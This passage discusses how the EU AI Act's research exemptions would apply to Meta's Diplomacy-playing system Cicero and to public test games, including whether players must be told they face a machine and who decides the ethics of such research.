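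Cicero itself might have been exempt from all these rules, because the Act does not apply to systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. If regulators accepted Meta's description of Cicero as purely a research project, the exemption would cover even the duty to tell players they were facing a machine.

A company testing a future product would have less protection. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Forty games against members of the public would probably count as real-world testing, so the company would have to comply with the disclosure rule. Whether the games were exempt could therefore depend on why the developer was running them.

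The research exemption applies at the stage where Park and colleagues want more oversight. The Act's preamble says that researchers should still follow recognized ethical and professional standards, but it doesn't say whether those standards allow them to enter a bot in a public game without telling the other players. The researchers' institutions would mainly decide that, along with an ethics board if they had one.
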